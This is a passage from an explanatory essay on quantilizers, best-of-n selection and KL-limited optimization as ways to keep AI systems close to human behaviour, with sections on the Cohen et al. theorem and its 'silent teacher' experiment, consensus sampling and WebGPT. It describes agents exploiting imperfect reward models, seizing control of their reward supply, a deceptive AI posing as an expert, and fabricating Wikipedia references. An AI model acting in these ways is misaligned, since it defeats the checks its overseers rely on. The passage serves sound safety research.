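If 0.1% of states are corrupt (r = 0.1%), the threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states meet it, and at most 3.2% of those can be corrupt, so the agent gets a true reward of at least 0.968 × 0.968, a shortfall of at most about 0.06. This limit on the shortfall rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 when 10% are.

An agent usually can't collect a high reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies instead. Everitt and colleagues explain that choosing at random among high-reward policies gives no protection, because very many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state, and the random choice then only decides the route to it. Their general agent instead finds groups of states that don't overlap, each supporting a good policy, and picks a group with probability proportional to its size. They call it unsuitable for practical use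 because the agent would first have to evaluate every policy. A base distribution of human behaviour partly avoids the problem of many policies leading to the same bad state, since the number of routes doesn't matter if people rarely take any of them.

### Sampling, and the choice of q

When a quantilizer picks at random from the best m of N sampled proposals, the bound holds exactly with 1/q = N/m, even for small samples. The pick's expected harm is the average harm of the best m, which is at most the total harm of all N draws divided by m. Picking at random from the best 10 of 1,000 therefore caps expected harm at 100 times that of a single base proposal. The pick beats 99.45% of base proposals on average, close to the ideal quantilizer's 99.5%. Best-of-100 (m = 1, N = 100) has the same cap and needs a tenth of the draws, but its pick ranks about half a percentage point lower on average.

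Sampling takes many draws when q is small, since a cap of a million requires at least a million. A model trained to produce a quantilizer's output directly would avoid this, but nobody can compute the worst-case cost that the training would have to minimize. One suggestion in the discussion of Taylor's work was to also train an adversary to propose cost functions that are low on the base distribution and high on the agent's actions. The guarantee would then cover only cost functions that the adversary could learn. In comments on a newsletter about risk-averse AI from the research group Forethought, a contributor to the newsletter still calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

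*When to use quantilization* offers a way to choose q. If the hidden loss averages k under the base, the q-quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q, and the designer can pick the q that maximizes this guarantee. Suppose the base policy's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and its hidden loss averages half a point.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
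|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 10 | 87.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

The best choice here is q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 adds 4.5 points of score but raises the possible hidden loss by 45 points, which leaves the guarantee no better than for imitation. The best q depends on how fast the score rises towards the top of the ranking. If people's actions all score about the same, imitation is best. Quantilizing is better when a fairly common kind of action scores much higher than the average one. Full optimization would be best only if scores rose faster than 1/q as q shrank, which the post calls pathological.

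The post also considers different assumptions about the hidden part of the value. If hidden losses have a known limit but hidden gains don't, the designer may as well take the top-scoring action, or imitate if that looks better. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizing fits tasks where people put everything important either into the score or into their own behaviour, and where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The post leaves it to future experiments to show whether any important real task meets these conditions.

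The hidden loss k is hard to measure. A team would need about three million recorded, disaster-free decisions to show with 95% confidence that a base policy causes disasters less than once in a million decisions. If the base is a learned model of people, the team also needs to know how often the model does things that people wouldn't.

### Softmax policies on the same scale

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the base. Taylor's *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* puts this method and the quantilizer in one family. The Rényi divergence of order α between the selected distribution Q and the base p is

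1/(α − 1) × log Σ Q(a)^α · p(a)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the likelihood-ratio cap as α grows without limit. Taylor's agent chooses the distribution that maximizes its average score minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With infinite α, the result is a quantilizer whose q depends on λ. With α = 1, it is a softmax policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to p(a)·exp(score/λ). The penalty weakens when α is below 1, and at α = 0 it applies only to actions that Q gives zero probability. The agent can then put almost all its probability on the top-scoring action and spread a tiny remainder over the rest, so it is practically a maximizer.

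The quantilizer uses only the ranking, but the softmax policy responds to the size of the scores. With λ = 10, the shop's softmax policy sends the refund promise, which scores 93, 61% of the time. If an error in the reward model raised that score to 193, the share would rise above 99.99%. The 0.3-quantilizer would send the refund promise a third of the time in both cases. A softmax policy can also favor a very rare proposal if its score is high enough. With λ = 5, a proposal a million times rarer than another is about as likely to be sent if it scores 69 points higher.

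The quantilizer's cap also applies to good actions. Taylor considers an AI that can solve a Sudoku, but not in the way a person would, so it nearly always fails when trained to imitate people filling in the grid. If the imitator succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer built on it succeeds at most once in 1,000. A softmax policy with a small enough λ could solve the puzzle, but it might use a method that people almost never use, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Taylor suggests that such cases might need Christiano's "meeting halfway", in which the person demonstrates a method that the AI can copy.

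### Whether a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a short output

One critic argued that a q-quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log2(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 for one in a million. The critic reasoned that about 2^n strategies take n bits to write down, so the best of them makes up roughly a fraction 2^−n of all strategies, and a quantilizer with q = 2^−n will do at least as well. Conversely, an optimizer can use a pseudo-random generator to list strategies. One from the top fraction q should appear within about the first 1/q entries, and writing down its position takes about log2(1/q) bits. The critic added that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were dissatisfied with the idea, and concluded that quantilizers were a failure.

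The first half assumes a base distribution in which any strategy with a short description is reasonably probable, as it would be if the agent drew strategies at random from all possible ones. "Type this program into a computer and run it" is then a likely strategy, whatever the program does. If the base distribution is instead what people would do, a dangerous strategy can have a short description and still be something almost nobody would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also gives its quantilizers a uniform base, so its analysis of them doesn't carry over directly to a human base.

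A reply to the critic describes people who steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 trained on them would do better. The reply grants that this is technically equivalent to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for an imitation of the people. If the seeds are fresh, that system is best-of-4, and it can make any human action at most four times as likely. A uniform base would be useless for this robot, because nearly all random motor commands would leave it twitching on the floor, and q would have to be astronomically small for it to make coffee. The equivalence therefore holds for a human base, but the system it describes is an optimizer that uses a few bits to choose among things people do, which is what the design was meant to be.

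### Where the score and the true goal part

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asked how the choice of q matters when the score is a good guide to the true goal for ordinary actions but not for the highest-scoring ones. If q is too large, the quantilizer keeps too many mediocre actions and achieves little. If q is too small, it may keep only actions whose scores are misleading. Suppose the score fails in the top 0.1% of the base distribution, and every action there does damage. A 0.1-quantilizer then does damage 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer always. The designer can't compute how harmful each action really is, and so may not know where the score starts to fail.

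Taylor's bound holds for all three, and the last one reaches it, with a thousand times the damage of the base. The theorem limits how much worse than people a quantilizer can be, but doesn't guarantee that it will be better. A designer who uses the bound to choose q, as in the table, needs to estimate the total hidden loss but doesn't need to know which actions cause it. In Armstrong's worst case, every action with a high score is very harmful. He attributes that failure to the score, since anything that optimized it would do badly.

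Armstrong also suggested choosing among all actions whose score is within a few per cent of the maximum. That would avoid mediocre actions, but he notes that the selection would be more likely to consist only of harmful ones. This method also puts no cap on expected harm, because the base might produce actions with such high scores extremely rarely. He also suggested arranging the task so that good actions are common. Suppose the job is to make one paperclip, the score stops rising after the first, and the operators leave suitable tools nearby. People can then see that a safe way to do it exists, and there are probably many similar ways. A quantilizer could then choose from a large group of safe actions without a small q.

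## When the base distribution is a learned model of humans

The bound on a quantilizer's harm is relative to its base distribution. In practice, this distribution is usually a model trained on people's behaviour, and the model can differ from what people would do. Suppose people never take some action in a certain situation, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. If the score ranks that action highest, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it 10% of the time and best-of-100 takes it 9.5% of the time. Both rules stay within their bounds, because they make the action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the model. But people take the action with probability zero, so neither rule's probability is within any finite multiple of theirs.

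Without selection, the same error produces one strange action in a thousand decisions, which may be tolerable. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. They are much more worried about systems that optimize on top of an imitator.

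### Which divergence training controls

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that maximizes a reward while staying within a limited KL divergence of a base policy. Language model developers use this kind of constraint, with an imitative model as the base. The reward is imperfect, and they assume that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous.

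KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Training an imitator reduces the divergence of people from the model, which averages log(people's probability / model's probability) over the actions people take. An action that nobody takes affects this average only by leaving less probability for the actions people do take. If the model gives such an action probability 0.001 and divides the rest in the same proportions as people do, the divergence is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so removing the error would barely improve the training objective.

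Safety depends on the agent's divergence from people. This divergence is an average over the actions the agent takes, and it is infinite if the agent ever does something people never do, as with Christiano's block-stacking robot. Developers can't compute it because they don't know the exact probabilities of people's actions, so they limit the agent's divergence from the model of people instead.

The paper's Proposition 1 shows that an agent can be close to the model in KL divergence, and the model close to people, without the agent being close to people. Suppose a trusted policy never plays heads, while the base policy and the agent both play heads with probability 0.005. The agent's divergence from the base is zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base is about 0.005 nats, but the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. Lowering the probability of heads brings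 the second divergence as close to zero as one likes, but the third stays infinite unless that probability is exactly zero.

This agent only copies its base, so its infinite divergence amounts to one unwanted heads in 200 plays. The proposition shows that the guarantee is missing, but not that an optimizer would find much to exploit without it.

### Simple behaviour in unprecedented situations

Theorem 1 is about what an optimizer could find. It assumes an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might describe how people act. The imitator starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted people's actions well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal model of reasoning that no real computer can carry out exactly.

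Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For each program in the mixture, there is another that behaves identically until E and then switches to pursuing the agent's reward. The second program is Δ bits longer because it has to describe E, the reward and a search for a high-reward policy, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The two make the same predictions until E, so data from before E cannot have changed that ratio.

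When E occurs, the reward-seeking programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. If Δ were 20, that would be about one part in a million. An agent that adopts their policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, however long it then continues. The theorem therefore shows that some policy gets nearly the maximum reward within this limit, even if the people in the training data would never behave that way.

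The agent can imitate the base, which uses none of its KL allowance, until something unprecedented happens, and then switch. Switching uses little of the allowance only if both E and the reward are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues think rewards often are, since a program that adds up incoming rewards is very short. If the agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that supplies it, it could do that within its KL allowance too.

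More training data makes the imitator more accurate, but the bound doesn't depend directly on the amount of data. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so later novel events take longer to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest novel event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. The proof uses events such as "the clock has reached step T". Some very large values of T, such as a one followed by a million zeros, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event that hasn't happened yet.

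The proof needs only a condition that the data have never tested, so the change in behaviour need not depend on something as odd as a clock reading. Cohen and colleagues compare the result with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison makes the problem plausible for real models but doesn't show how much probability they assign to reward-seeking behaviour. A neural network might assign much less than the ideal Bayesian does, or it might assign more.

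### The silent teacher

To look for the effect in a real model, the same paper used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive the reply's sentiment was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

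The researchers found that the usual KL penalty, when set low, stopped constraining the agent once it discovered a strategy with enough reward, and when set high, prevented it from learning at all. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

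With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. Its empty replies counted as neutral, scoring 0.5 each. Silence also left room for more replies, and the teacher made more room by switching from double to single line spacing. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all its budget on the same change but couldn't reliably stay silent.

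The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the less optimized teacher won, with 95% margins of error.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
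| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

They also doubled the episode length to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent still behaves like its base, because one early change can affect everything that follows.

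A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from people than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure human conversations.

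The experiment does not test one step of the argument. In the theorem, the harmful behaviour is simple because a short program can search for high reward, whereas silence is simple for another reason and happens to earn high reward here. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian, and condescending silence is not catastrophic. The results do show that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then continues by itself.

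### What carries over to quantilizers and best-of-n

Theorem 1 is about agents that optimize under a KL constraint, which quantilizers and best-of-n are not. But its proof shows that the imitator gives every possible continuation at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which is stronger than a KL bound. So the reward-seeking policy also fits within a likelihood-ratio cap of 2^Δ.

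The previous section explained that no rule with the same cap has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. So if a quantilizer ranks complete courses of action and q is at most 2^−Δ, it must score at least as well on average as the reward-seeking policy. If only dangerous behaviour scores that well, the quantilizer will be dangerous. In best-of-n, each draw comes from the reward-seeking part of the mixture with probability at least 2^−Δ. About 3 × 2^Δ draws therefore have a 95% chance of including at least one from that part, and the winner will then score at least as high as that draw. For Δ = 20, this is about three million draws.

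Changing the measure of divergence doesn't help either. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on selecting among model outputs, reports an argument that KL penalties can be too weak to stop a system from exploiting its reward model, and that it is safer to penalize the χ² divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. But a cap of 2^Δ on every ratio limits the Rényi divergence of every order to Δ bits, so it also limits χ², which is a function of the order-2 divergence. These stricter measures still compare the agent with the imitator, so they can't detect an error the imitator already contains.

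Total variation distance is a much worse constraint than a finite KL limit or a likelihood-ratio cap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. An agent allowed a distance of 0.1 can move a tenth of its probability to the top-scoring action even if the base never takes that action. The other two constraints at least rule out actions the base never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-optimal actions gain probability under a total variation constraint, so it would be unsafe even with a perfect model of people.

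The size of Δ determines how much the theorem matters for selection in practice. A program containing a tree search and Bayes' rule would probably take hundreds of bits in an ordinary programming language, and nobody can draw even 2^100 samples. Even the experiment's milder change would take many samples to reach. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 complete conversations for a divergence of 10 nats and about 1.3 billion for 20 nats. A single application of best-of-16 produces a much smaller divergence than either.

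Stepwise selection needs far fewer draws. With best-of-16 at each of 25 steps, the cap reaches 2^100 after only 400 draws. The score would have to favour the same course at each step, which it may not. But if the imitator continues a pattern once it starts, as Mixtral did with silence, selection may need to favour that pattern only for the first few steps.

Weak selection is still unsafe when the base contains a large error. The example at the start of this section needed only 100 draws because the model gave the bad action a one-in-a-thousand chance. Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the probability that an ideal imitator assigns to reward-seeking behaviour, but no upper bound, and a real model may assign more.

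### An imitator that asks for help

A learned model may give some actions more probability than people do. One remedy is an imitator that underestimates every probability, like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, the demonstrator acts instead.

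Suppose two models are plausible. The first gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The imitator sends A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.3, never sends C on its own, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time.

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as probable, itself included. A smaller α admits more models, so the imitator is safer but asks more often. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, this probability is at least 99%.

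As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator, so Cohen and colleagues recommend using the imitator as the base policy. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

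The same inequality restores the quantilizer's bound. If selection multiplies the imitator's probabilities by at most 1/q, each proposal ends up at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the demonstrator. The quantilizer may then also have to ask for help. If the plausible models agree on only 0.5% of the probability, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that to at most 50%, so it must ask at least half the time. Best-of-n can rank "ask" below every real proposal and still multiply probabilities by at most n. With a 10% chance of asking on each draw, best-of-4 would then ask only once in 10,000 decisions on average.

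In a toy test, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had an imitator learn from a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations don't match their preferred mix of features. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

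The general guarantee is much weaker. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so asking must become rare, though it may never stop. But with the values of w and α above, the limit is more than 10^31 for each possible action, which says nothing useful about any real deployment. The authors call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better bound exists. Starting with a long period of demonstrations could help by giving the true model more weight before the imitator acts.

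They also prove that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely when the imitator runs. The bound on their probability also shrinks slowly, at roughly the inverse cube of a logarithm. Part of the difficulty is that the actions the demonstrator takes on request also count. If the imitator already takes an action as often as the demonstrator would, the requested actions make it slightly more common, and these small excesses can build up over many steps.

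All these results assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic for a person. Nobody knows how to run the full method on a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base policy. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set. They are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people.

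*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a more practical related method. It starts from k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

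A small test of consensus sampling combined two ordinary sources of images with a third that hid a credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images for 30 prompts. It declined 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and none with R = 4. The test was easy because the ordinary sources assigned almost no probability to the doctored images. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

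Two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same page of text, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the algorithm would nearly always decline to produce long text. Models overlap more on short factual answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes tracking rejections and excluding models that appear unsafe for a task, to keep the system responsive. Neither method removes an error that all the models share. If every model gives a bad action a probability of 0.001, their agreement is not evidence that people would take it.

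Other researchers have applied pessimism to the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to underestimate rewards and then trained a policy on it. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but one trained on the pessimistic model did better without it. If such a reward model gave low scores to strange behaviour, errors in the base distribution would matter less, but the system would depend on the reward model to recognize every kind of strangeness.

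### What an accurate predictor leaves to choose from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked what would happen if the imitator were very good. Given enough detail about a person and a situation, it might predict with near certainty that the person will do X. A quantilizer would then have almost nothing to choose from. If X has a probability of 0.999, a 0.01-quantilizer still does X at least 90% of the time. If the person would certainly have done X, the remaining 0.001 of probability comes entirely from the model's mistakes, and selection can only amplify them.

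One reply was that a person could have made many different plans, and often makes a particular one because of what happened to come to mind. A designer could vary the starting conditions, for example by reordering a list of options, making the room slightly warmer or mentioning a few random words, and have the model predict what the person would do in each case. The predictions would give a real spread of human behaviour. But changing the conditions can also make the decisions worse. For example, a simulated person deciding whether to wear a jacket will decide worse if the model is given the wrong temperature. A model trained on many people has some spread anyway, because its input usually doesn't specify which of them to imitate, but its base distribution then includes the careless and malicious people in the data as well as the careful ones.

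Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a developer who asks a language model for the plan of a good and extremely capable person, then samples repeatedly and keeps the best plan. Jermyn argues that the repeated sampling adds little. With few samples, the result is about as good as what the person in the prompt would produce. With many, the system may find the work of an exceptional biologist on her best day, but it may also find the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be her. He thinks a quantilizer can become more capable than the model it samples from only by becoming more dangerous.

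As Jermyn says, the guarantee weakens in step with the selection pressure, but the danger grows only if harmful plans tend to score well. His objection is strongest for tasks that people can hardly do, where a brilliant plan may be more likely to come from an impostor than from a human. The prompt can also add risk, because asking for an extremely capable person moves the model away from ordinary human behaviour, with no known limit on how far.

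A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, not to make imitators safer. The commenter thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. On that view, a developer should examine what the model does without selection, particularly in situations unlike its training data, before deciding how many proposals to draw.

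## WebGPT, which copied human browsing and chose answers by predicted preference

In December 2021, OpenAI described WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). It was an early large language-model system with all three parts of the design: one model imitated people, another predicted which answers people would prefer, and best-of-n selection chose among the imitator's answers. OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, in versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, for instance of why society treats some words as bad.

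### The browser, the imitator and the score

GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so the team built a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the situation, which was its only memory of earlier steps, and replied with one command. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, go back, find text on a page, quote a passage or stop and answer. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy answers from there. In one example from the paper, the question is how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The summary lists a search, a click on a page about gifts from crows, a quotation from it and a return to the search results, and shows that 96 actions are left. When the browsing ended, the model received the question and its collected quotations and wrote a paragraph or so that cited them.

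People used the same browser through a graphical interface and recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the commands and answers in these demonstrations, which they call behaviour cloning. The resulting model was the base policy.

To provide data for the reward model that scores answers, contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, which included references, spending around ten minutes on each pair. The team trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons with it. The overseer was a group of 56 contractors who produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. Five of them supplied about half of the data.

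WebGPT made 4, 16 or 64 complete attempts at each question, each with its own browsing, and returned the answer with the highest score. Because it selected once among finished attempts rather than at every command, selection could make any course of browsing and answering at most 64 times as likely as it would have been without selection.

### How much selection added

The table gives the main results for the largest model. Ties count as half a win.

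| Answers compared | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Best-of-64 against single answers from the cloned model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against single answers from the cloned model | 58% |

For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations and hired new raters, who got much shorter instructions. The researchers consider this the less meaningful test because many Reddit questions receive only a few low-effort answers, raters may have recognized WebGPT's style, and people on the forum want original explanations rather than something already on the web.

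Reinforcement learning trained the cloned model to score higher on the same reward model, with a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Over a whole attempt, the trained model diverged from the cloned one by about 12 nats. Best-of-64 diverges by at most 3.2 nats, by the formula given earlier, so reinforcement learning moved nearly four times as far from the cloned model for a smaller gain. Applying best-of-n to the trained model did little better than applying it to the cloned model.

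The team suggests several reasons why reinforcement learning helped less than selection. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and evaluate what it had found with hindsight. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from cloned models, with or without selection, so it may have been more likely to overrate answers produced by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the attempts less varied, which gave selection a narrower range of answers to choose from. Careful tuning of the cloned model closed much of the gap first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning had come from a poor baseline.

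The best n depended on the model's size. A developer with a fixed amount of computing per answer can draw more answers from a small model or fewer from a large one. The team estimated that the efficient combinations were 4 draws for the model with 760 million parameters, 16 for the one with 13 billion and 64 for the one with 175 billion. If computing is proportional to parameters times draws, the last combination uses about 3,700 times as much per answer as the first. Even four draws made a significant difference to human preferences, according to *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-n.

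These values of n use computing efficiently, but they don't show where true quality would peak. To estimate them, the team used a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the team expected it to become too optimistic at much larger n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured how true quality can fall when answers are optimized too strongly against a reward model, which the next section describes.

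### How a copy can beat the people it copies

A person who researches the same question on different days sometimes finds an excellent page at once and sometimes settles for a mediocre one. A faithful copy varies in the same way, so a single answer from it should win about half of its comparisons with a person's answer. WebGPT, however, made 64 attempts for each attempt by a demonstrator. If the copy were perfect and the score ranked answers exactly as the raters did, the best of its 64 answers would beat a new human answer 64 times in 65, or 98% of the time. A demonstrator could have written any of those answers on a good day, but selection produces answers of that quality routinely.

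WebGPT fell well short of 98% partly because its score was unreliable. Best-of-64 won only 68% of comparisons even against single answers from its own cloned model, because the reward model made mistakes and any two raters agreed only 73% of the time.

The second was that the cloned model was apparently worse than the demonstrators, so selection had to make up that gap before it could produce any lead. We can estimate the gap if all the win rates reflect a single scale of quality, as in the reward model. Best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons with the cloned model, which puts it about 0.75 points higher, and 56% of comparisons with the demonstrators, which puts it 0.24 points above them. The cloned model would then be 0.51 points below the demonstrators and win only 37% of comparisons with them. By the same method, the model trained by reinforcement learning would win 45%.

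Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points. A gain of 0.75 points from demonstrations alone would therefore take nearly six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations, if the trend continued that far.

Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, since imitation alone wouldn't be expected to win more than half the time, although an imitator might pass 50% by being less erratic than the people it copies. In either case, the improvement depends on the imitator being able to produce good answers.

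### What the raters could not see

The raters who compared WebGPT's answers with the demonstrators' followed the same procedure as the raters whose choices trained the reward model. The 56% preference for WebGPT therefore shows that selection improved the qualities they judged, but it doesn't measure anything they missed.

To judge whether an answer was true, the contractors checked that each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They didn't have to research the questions themselves, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective. A false claim could pass if the quotation beside it looked convincing, and an answer could leave out an important fact that none of its references mentioned. WebGPT led the demonstrators overall, but even by this standard OpenAI described their accuracy as similar.

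Experts seem to judge such answers differently from WebGPT's raters. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to compare human and model answers, then analysed 50 of their written justifications and 50 by WebGPT's raters. The specialists cited factuality 36 times and the raters 20. Completeness was decisive 12 times for the specialists and 6 for the raters, who more often favoured short answers and specific details. The two groups had judged answers to different questions, and the specialists' justifications were about three times as long, which may account for part of the difference.

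People can also prefer answers whose citations don't support them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by newer language models that could search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, users' preference for an answer rose with the number of supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, so the irrelevant citations may not have caused the preference, but a reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to reward irrelevant citations.

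WebGPT did worse on questions unlike those in its training. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. It sometimes quoted very unreliable pages, so many of its errors came with a source.

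Selection may keep a bias that also affects the scores, as a small test of cultural assumptions illustrates. The team asked the cloned 175-billion-parameter model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America, and four focused on another named culture. The highest-scoring answer noted that there is no typical *American* wedding, so best-of-64 would have returned an answer that assumed the question was about America.

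Win rates are also insensitive to rare harms. A disastrous answer counts as only one lost comparison, so if one answer in 1,000 were disastrous, the win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If the cloned model gave such an answer once in 100,000 questions, best-of-64 could raise the rate to about one in 1,560, and a test with 500 questions would still probably include no disastrous answers.

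Selecting among finished attempts also can't undo harm the attempts have already done. WebGPT ran all 64 attempts before the reward model scored any of them. If one attempt in 100,000 did damage while browsing, running 64 would make damage about 64 times more likely than running one, whatever scores the attempts later received. This risk was small in WebGPT because its browser could only search and follow existing links.

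### The team's own warnings

Nakano and colleagues warned that their method gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. In a trial with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, inaccurate answers seemed more common when the question assumed that the false belief was true, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. As one remedy, they suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

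The WebGPT paper also warns that people might trust the model too much. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its citations made its answers seem authoritative.

A third warning was about web access during training. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this trick once the model discovered it, even if no demonstrator had ever used it. With best-of-n, the chosen attempt would be at most n times as likely to involve the trick as a single attempt by the cloned model. The team thought WebGPT was far too weak to exploit its access dangerously, but wanted more capable models to face a higher burden of proof before being given web access.

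### What later research assistants kept

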